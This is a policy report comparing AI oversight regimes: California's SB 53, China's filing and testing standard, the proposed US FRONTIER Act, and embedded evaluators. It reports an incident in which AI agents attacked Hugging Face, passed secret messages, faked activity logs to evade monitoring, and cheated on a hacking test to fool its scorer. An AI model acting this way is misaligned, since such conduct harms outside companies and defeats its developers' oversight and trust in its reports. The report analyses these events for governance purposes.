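The first three categories are straightforward, but they would exclude some much worse events. If criminals stole the weights of a very dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California under the first category until somebody was injured.

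The fourth is harder to judge than Snow's answer suggests. It requires deception. When Arnold and Llerena analysed the breach in July, they could not tell whether the models had tried to hide their actions or had just used every available means to finish the task. In late August, after the hearing, investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a fairly clear example of deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring.

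The exclusion for evaluations may not help OpenAI either, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The text excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's evaluation tested whether models could hack a target inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI had not designed it to produce an attack on a real company, and it does not seem to have been a test of deception.

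The remaining requirement is that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little, so the phrase must mean more than a slight increase. The breach did little financial damage and was far from a disaster that kills 50 people. But the law names unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control as two routes to catastrophe, and these models did both. On the evidence now public, OpenAI could have filed a report under a reasonable reading of the law, but it would be hard to prove that it had to.

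This uncertainty matters because the developer is the first to decide whether it must report, and usually decides alone. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a model's deception and increased danger conditions for reporting, even though officials would often need a report to find out about either.

OpenAI did disclose the breach publicly, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the company also told the European AI Office. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed incidents of their own, which SB 53 did not cover either. But voluntary disclosure is incomplete. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to a May attack that the company had not previously disclosed, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website.

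A stricter reading of SB 53 would not have helped California much in July, though. The report would have had to include only a date, a reason and a short statement, and OpenAI's blog post contained more than that.

### The case for a narrow definition

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach involving AI companies. The law is limited for good reason. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt counted as an incident, developers could send the state thousands of reports, and a small office might miss an important one.

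A broad reporting duty could also lead companies to run easier tests, since any test that went wrong might create a legal problem. Writing reports takes engineers away from fixing the problem, and a description of a new attack could help others repeat it. Newsom's office adds that the legislature can update the law as threats change.

These arguments work well against reporting every misbehaving model, but are much weaker against reporting an attack that reaches an outside company's servers. Such an attack is rare, easy to recognise and already harmful to someone, and a four-line confidential form is a small burden. Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing that burden further by accepting a brief notice at first and a fuller account once the developer has dealt with the incident. They would also require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt.

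By late August OpenAI was saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company had earlier opposed the law. California needs a new statute to widen the definition. New York may be able to act sooner, because from January 2027 its office can add reporting requirements by regulation. These could plausibly include attacks on outsiders that injure nobody.

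## China: testing and filing before public release

Before launching a chatbot for the Chinese public, a company must test it for prohibited content, let officials test it too, and wait for them to accept its filing. The EU asks for a report by launch day but doesn't make the developer wait for approval, and President Trump's June order ruled out mandatory preclearance. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the Chinese process, according to a notice from the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). But the tests hardly cover the dangerous abilities that American and British testers look for.

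### The legal duties

The duties come from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with six other central government departments. The Measures took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That phrase is broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot, and the Measures set no threshold for computing power or revenue.

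Under Article 19, providers must cooperate with inspectors. They have to explain the sources and types of their training data, their labeling rules and how their algorithms work, and give "necessary" technical and data support. The article doesn't mention model weights, though an inspector could argue that some investigations need them. Officials must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

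A provider that breaks the Measures can face penalties under several other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover the violation, officials can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which presumably means blocking it.

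Article 17 doesn't say that filing must come before launch. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which it refers to, allow filing up to ten working days after a service starts. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes two scholars who disagree about what happened next. Matt Sheehan found that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many companies now only register their assessments with local offices. Both could be right about different companies, because the system has a full route and a lighter one.

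### Filing step by step

The fullest public description of the process is the Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies. A company first gets a filing form from the provincial cyberspace office. It then tests its own model and writes a security assessment report. It submits the report with its user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions, and describes its training data and how its algorithm works.

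The company also gives officials access to its programming interface and two kinds of test account, one with its extra content moderation and one without. Officials can therefore see whether the model itself avoided a prohibited answer or a filter blocked it. But the Guangzhou guide doesn't require a helpful-only model, so this access falls short even of AL1, the lowest level that Charnock and colleagues propose.

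The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the model fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model, then resubmits. If it passes, the national CAC reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review. The company then gets a filing number or has to start the filing over. The guide gives no deadline for either review.

Apps that call an already filed model through an interface must register with the local office, but they don't need to submit a security assessment report. They must show users which filed model they run on and its filing number.

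### The numbers in the national standard

The government set out the detailed tests in GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), a comparison of Chinese and British registers, calls it a de facto benchmark for registering large models. Companies that take the tests, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

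The standard builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. A translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the earlier document already called for a keyword library, a bank of questions for testing the model's answers and another for testing its refusals. These are the main figures in the 2025 version:

| What the developer tests | Size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
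|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | – | 4,000 items of each type by hand, and 10% of the data by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable in each check |
| Refusal of forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Refusal of legitimate questions | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 2,000 safety questions must cover 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. The developer must update its question banks at least monthly. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly. It may not train on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

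The 90% mark applies to the model's output before filtering, so a developer can't pass by putting a strict filter on a model that would otherwise fail. The developer also can't pass by making the model refuse every sensitive question, because the legitimate questions include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

### A model that fails twice

Suppose a developer tests a new chatbot on the smallest samples allowed, and its training data has already passed.

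| Test | Needed | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, checked by hand | 900 of 1,000 | 931 | 924 | 928 |
| Acceptable answers, checked by software | 900 of 1,000 | 946 | 940 | 943 |
| Refusals of forbidden questions | At least 285 of 300 | 291 | 282 | 287 |
| Refusals of legitimate questions | At most 15 of 300 | 24 | 11 | 14 |
| Result | | Fail | Fail | Pass |

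The first version refuses too many legitimate questions, at 8%. The developer retrains it to refuse less often, but the second version refuses only 94% of forbidden questions. The third version passes every test, but passes the two refusal tests only narrowly.

A model that refuses 94% of forbidden questions in the long run would still pass a 300-question test by chance about 28% of the time, and the developer could run the test again if the model failed.

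The bigger weakness is that the pass marks are averages over all the risks. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 safety questions are about promoting terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. The third version gave 72 unacceptable answers in the manual check, so it could have failed all 25 and still passed. If 20 of the 500 forbidden questions are about terrorism, a sample of 300 would include about 12. The model wrongly answered 13 forbidden questions, so it could have answered all 12.

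An average across a model's answers would be a poor test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, because one good answer may be enough. An average might be acceptable for detecting a chatbot that is often rude about ethnic minorities.

### What the tests look for, and what they miss

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first is content that violates "socialist core values", for example by inciting subversion, harming the national image or promoting violence and pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. In its summary of the 2024 document, CSET distinguished risks that other countries also recognise from those specific to Chinese censorship. Zou and Zhang, who are legal and media scholars, say the Interim Measures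 focus particularly on the safety and security of information content.

None of the 31 is a dangerous capability in the sense that AISI or CAISI uses. A request for bomb-making instructions would probably count as forbidden content, but a model that refuses it passes, whether or not it could give working instructions. The standard includes no test like the simulated company network on which the two institutes tested Kimi K3. It does include instructions for developers to audit their code and regularly check their models for backdoors. These are more relevant to frontier risks, but the standard sets no pass mark for either.

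Some Chinese testing of dangerous capabilities happens outside the filing system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a November 2025 report in which a government-affiliated institute tested 15 code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two of them high risk.

Internal deployment is exempt. Article 2 excludes companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public.

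It is less clear whether the duty applies to a developer that only publishes weights. The Measures define providers as those who offer generative AI services, including "through programmable interfaces and other means". Posting a file for others to run doesn't look much like offering a service, so the duty probably falls on whichever company then hosts the model for the Chinese public. By then, people anywhere in the world may already have downloaded the weights.

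Updates are another gap. Under the standard, the developer repeats the safety assessment in-house after an important update. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to only one of its more than 1,100 existing filings. Some developers may file a new version as a new service, but officials probably never test most updates.

### Changes in 2026

The CAC still cited the Interim Measures as the basis for filing in November 2026, and the main legal changes this year have come through other instruments. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on AI governance, reports that the amendment brought AI ethics, risk monitoring and safety assessment into the law. Article 20, as quoted in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), directs the state to strengthen all three. This gives the filing system a firmer legal basis but doesn't require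 developers to run any new tests.

Officials have also addressed particular kinds of product. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, includes new measures on services that imitate human companionship. *Boiling the Frog* reports that three agencies issued opinions on AI agents and that a mandatory safety standard for agent applications is planned. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the Chinese rules currently cover training data, models and their output, but not agents as such.

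The most ambitious plan came from the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. On November 3 one of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, said the government would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods, guidance and "sandboxes" where they could experiment under regulators' supervision.

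Standards for the whole life cycle could cover training and internal use, which the filing system leaves out. But Wang gave no threshold or date, and it isn't clear whether companies would disclose incidents to officials, the public or both. The agency had promised in July to speed up work on an AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI as of November 4.

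Wang also called on countries to coordinate their vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency responses, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). China and the United States had agreed in September to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

### How much other countries can learn from it

The Chinese system is good evidence that a government can require tests before release without halting launches. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 completed filings by the end of 2025. Another 497 followed in the first ten months of 2026, or about 50 a month, compared with CAISI's two or so evaluations. Foreign companies also file. Apple's AI service recently completed a filing that extended it to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案*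 (2026).

China can handle this volume because developers do much of the testing, provincial offices do the first review, and apps built on filed models go through the lighter process. Another government could copy that division of labour. It would also have far fewer models to test if it covered only those at the frontier.

But the figures understate how hard it would be to test for dangerous capabilities. An official can judge most chatbot answers in about a minute, but testing whether a model can attack a realistic network requires someone to build the network first, and AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. American plans for early testing resemble the Chinese system mostly in their timing, although *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, a newsletter essay from May, says the resemblance is close.

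China could add harder tests to its existing system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* calls the current assessments and monitoring a foundation that could be extended to more severe threats. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Chinese regulators already have the authority and capacity to do this, since their content rules are far more onerous than Western rules on catastrophic risk. The argument is convincing on authority, at least for public services, but less convincing on capacity, because experience checking for subversive content doesn't prepare regulators to judge a virology protocol.

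Even as a test of content, the system is hard to assess from outside. Developers write their own question banks, and the CAC, which also polices online speech, decides whether to accept the results. Its November notice gives the number of services that completed filing but not the number that failed. In a note to its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly models are replaced.

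The Interim Measures require no outside check on officials' tests and set out no way to appeal a rejection. This matters more when officials can keep a product off the market, because a developer whose model fails for describing a historical event accurately has little choice but to change the answer and file again.

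## The FRONTIER Act and other US proposals for mandatory audits

No federal law requires American developers to open their models or internal records to an outside auditor. The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925) would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. They took it from the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they had released in June (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

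LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and neither appears to have acted on it by early December. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Their leaders want an AI law, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

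### Whom the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that sorts developers into tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
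| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; report on internal use; register with the government |
| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period | Hire a licensed auditor for continuing assessment |

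Republican Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, argues that this limits the bill to "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and leaves startups alone. But a company has to meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so an independent laboratory that spent $20 billion on a model for its own research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and need no auditor.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would review the thresholds every two years and could raise them by regulation, but only Congress could lower them if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

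### What developers would publish and report

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's, with the same thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but it also covers help with a cyber weapon. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that is already public.

Any frontier developer would have to publish a report, much like today's model cards, by the time it releases a new model. A developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons could postpone publication if it sends the report to the under secretary by that release. Anthropic's early distribution of Mythos Preview might have qualified for this delay.

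Large developers would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In California each developer largely writes its own rules, but under this bill the under secretary would set minimum requirements within 180 days of its becoming law. Developers would then be less tempted to make commitments too vague to enforce.

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If lives were in imminent danger, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Theft of weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, which would fix two gaps in California's law. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach if the models involved were above the computing threshold. Republican Erin Houchin cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment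 that week as a reason for the bill.

Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day it continued would count as a new violation. A developer that went a year without a required auditor could owe up to $365 million.

### How a licensed audit would work

The bill calls its licensed auditors "independent verification organizations". An applicant for a licence gives the under secretary a plan that sets out its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it will check that developers fix problems, and how its methods will keep up with the technology. The under secretary may grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

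Each very large developer then chooses and hires an auditor. The deadline is one year after the under secretary first licenses an auditor with room for a client. An administration that disliked the law could therefore keep the duty from ever beginning by licensing nobody. Even under a willing administration, the first report could take more than two years. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due on December 28. If the first licence followed three months later, developers would have until March 2029 to hire an auditor, and the first report could arrive as late as September 2029.

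The developer must give the auditor prompt access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, as far as the assessment reasonably requires. The developer may impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect its secrets, and the auditor must disclose any material limit on its access. The bill doesn't mention model weights or versions of the model without safeguards. "Systems" could plausibly include both, but the under secretary would be wise to state this in the regulations.

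The auditor reports at least every six months, and a fixed sequence follows:

| Days after the developer receives the report | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The under secretary receives the report at the same moment as the developer |
| 14 | The developer tells the auditor how it will respond to the recommendations |
| 21 | The auditor gives an opinion on whether that response is adequate |
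| 30 | The developer sends the under secretary that opinion and a summary of the findings, and publishes a redacted report |

Officials could ask for the unredacted report and the evidence behind it, so the developer could not withhold what it cut from the public version. They could also demand an extra assessment at any time. But unlike the European Commission, the US government would have no right to run the model itself. If the auditor tested the model badly, officials could order another audit but not repeat the tests themselves.

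The auditor has seven days to report new information that overturns an earlier finding. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. For less urgent problems, the bill requires the developer to respond to the auditor's recommendations but not to follow them, though the under secretary could add that requirement by regulation.

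The auditor judges safeguards adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. Suppose an auditor expects a model to bring $40 billion in benefits and sees a 2% chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $20 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. A model with the same risk but only $10 billion in benefits would fail. Few people would accept a 2% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster in exchange for $40 billion in benefits, and nobody can estimate such probabilities well.

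### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The bill doesn't say who pays a licensed auditor, but the developer presumably would, since it must "retain" one. In a separate annual audit, a third party checks whether a large developer followed its own framework. The bill lets the developer pay for that audit but not make the fee depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The under secretary would write the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed auditors and require them to disclose their sources of income.

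In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on a similar proposal by OpenAI, Khan (2026) raises the usual objection that the audited company hires and pays the auditor. The problem could be worse in AI than in accounting. So few companies would be in the top tier that losing one client might ruin an auditor, and the bill does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

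The bill holds auditors to account mainly through their licences. The under secretary must revoke an auditor's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete or if it broke its other duties. An auditor also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out not to have adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives auditors a strong reason to record problems in writing.

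That incentive works only if the under secretary is willing to revoke licences when there may be only two or three auditors in the country. The bill bars auditors from knowingly misleading the government but sets no fine for doing so. It also makes them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Supporters could reply, probably correctly, that no sensible firm would audit a frontier developer if one mistake might leave it liable for a pandemic. But this immunity leaves the threat of losing a licence as nearly the only deterrent to bad audits.

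Khan suggests rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer select them. The under secretary could probably require both under the bill's broad rulemaking power. It might be better to have every very large developer pay a fee into a common fund, which the government would use to pay the auditors it assigned. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would at least report every year on how independent the auditors were.

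### Emergency orders and the override of state laws

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Before making that finding, the secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could get a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violating either order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

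In some respects this is fairer than the letter that took Fable 5 off the market in June. The secretary would have to describe the danger, say what would end the order and notify Congress within three days. But courts could review a provisional order before it became final only on constitutional grounds, and 45 days is more than twice as long as Fable 5 was unavailable.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another letter like the one in June would still be possible, because officials could use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign intelligence services.

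The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, presents the override of state law as a way to avoid a "patchwork" of rules.

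A single federal standard is reasonable, but the timing is flawed. The override of state law would take effect immediately, while the federal incident-reporting system could take 180 days and the frameworks a year. For several months, developers might have no enforceable duty to report incidents to state or federal government. Khan warns of the same gap in OpenAI's plan. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

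### Mandatory testing by the government

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the June blueprint on which Khan comments, proposes that CAISI itself test the most capable models before public release. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. CAISI would also certify private assessors, who would periodically examine internal deployments, security and progress towards self-improving AI.

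CAISI would have a legal deadline for evaluating each model. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, each evaluation takes that long and CAISI can run two at once. If five developers submit models on the same day, three can release theirs untested once the deadline passes. Simultaneous submissions are plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models on a single day in September.

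OpenAI partly anticipates the objection. It wants Congress to give CAISI money, faster hiring and classified computers first, and to make testing compulsory only when the office is ready. It also wants to avoid a "single institutional gatekeeper". But developers tend to release models in clusters, so an agency that was ready in January could be overwhelmed by June, and a shortage of officials is a poor reason to hold back a harmless model. Khan instead proposes a limited extension when CAISI misses a deadline. This seems better because the developer would still know how long its release could be delayed.

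Khan estimates that the June House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks that expert staff and classified facilities would strain this budget more than computing for ordinary tests would. The FRONTIER Act gives CAISI no role. It would require the under secretary's new office to license auditors and review every developer's incident reports, but the only money it provides for the office is fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

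The best argument for private auditors is that developers can pay for specialists whom the government would struggle to hire. Khan replies that private auditing makes sense when there are too many products for officials to examine, but that there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers would not depend on a developer's fees and could work more closely with classified information. Khan concedes that the workload could grow as companies use more versions of their models internally, so a mix of government testers and private auditors may be sensible. The government could run the tests that require classified information, and private auditors could check the company's routine records.

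Anthropic published a rival plan eight days after OpenAI's. Anthropic's plan would require independent evaluation and let the government block or delay dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wanted to extend Trump's June order to require tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research.

| | FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's June plan |
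|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model or developer | Licensed private auditors | CAISI before release, certified assessors periodically | At least one independent evaluator |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | Left to Congress | 10^25 operations |
| State laws | Overrides those on catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits and incidents | Overrides those on frontier safety | Overrides only the functions a federal law specifically covers |

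Anthropic (2026) adds that complying with a federal law should not protect a developer from liability under state law, and that states should keep their full powers unless the federal law is strong.

### Amodei's November proposals and the charge of capture

By November, Amodei wanted controls on training as well as release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, limits on AI improving itself, and "pacing the frontier". The law would let the government block training that was too risky. Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that careful developers can make it safely.

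The limit on self-improvement would make a developer wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Michael Parekh, citing Reuters, reports in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving outside testers at least 20 business days. Sixty days would be about twice that minimum, and 14 days would be half of it. The wait would also begin before the internal use that most worries Amodei.

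*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that a regulated industry has bent to its own advantage, for example by making compliance too expensive for new competitors.

Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a bill he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he said a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley. He has a point about computing thresholds, because the same amount of computation gets cheaper every year. But Anthropic's June plan,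 as Quartz (2026) describes it, also required either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. If the October draft kept that condition, it would cover few startups.

Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks's alternative relies on those companies. In September he said that safety was up to developers and that fears about AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

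Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture. His proposals could help Anthropic if the government blocked a rival's training run while letting Anthropic's continue. They could also hurt Anthropic if it had the strongest model, because it would have to wait before using that model to build the next one, giving competitors time to catch up. The FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties fall on the richest companies, so it is poorly suited to keeping small companies out.

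Regulatory capture is a more serious danger in the technical rules that would follow any of these laws. Khan points out that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improving AI decides what counts as dangerous, and that OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop such measures with the developers and rely on their data. The government can't easily do without the companies' expertise, but it can publish its methods, have outsiders check them and have officials decide the final wording, as Khan recommends. It would need capable staff of its own to do that well.

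## Private evaluators inside AI companies

Private evaluators have probably seen more of how Anthropic and OpenAI train and monitor their models than any government has. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually in its offices and on its equipment, with access close to an employee's. Unlike regulatory access, this access is granted by agreement, and the developer can withdraw it. Officials may still come to rely on the results, because CAISI and AISI mostly test models, and the state reporting laws yield little more than developers' own accounts of themselves. American lawmakers already consult these organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has testified to the US Senate about misaligned AI, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

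Testing a model just before release can miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its example is good. According to OpenAI, the model that mainly drove the breach was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, so a test tied to a product launch would never have taken place.

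### The Hugging Face investigation

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the models had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned two days but invited them back twice when the first set of data was too limited. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

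Goyal and colleagues list the main restrictions. The investigators could answer only seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between July 7 and July 13.

Within those limits, the investigators got unusually good evidence. They spoke to OpenAI staff and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the raw chain of thought. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, says that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a hacking test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents tried to disguise their cheating, but mostly to fool the test's automatic scorer, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive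 people. This weakens the argument that California's law covered the breach, because the law has a deception requirement.

The narrow scope left out some of the questions a regulator would most want answered. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. The investigators could not examine either, nor could they assess OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to prevent another breach or the extent of the security damage. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

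Another serious limit was that the model was unavailable. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the prototype after the breach, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had attacked another company, but it meant the model could not be run again with slightly different instructions to see whether it still attacked, which would have been the most direct way to find out why it did. The Decoder reports that METR had called for investigations of serious incidents to establish what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training produced them. The transcripts gave some evidence about the motives, but the role of training was out of scope.

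Three people could not read all those transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. That model was itself responsible for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. In one case, the AI's write-up did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. The investigators saw no sign that this was deliberate, but a future investigation would be safer if it also used a model from another developer.

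OpenAI's control of the scope mattered more than its power to redact. METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR also took no payment, as is its usual policy.

In its technical report, OpenAI said the assessment had informed its own analysis and that it had also brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. CrowdStrike may have examined questions that METR could not, but it was working as OpenAI's adviser.

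### The White House accord

In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On September 29, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

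1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
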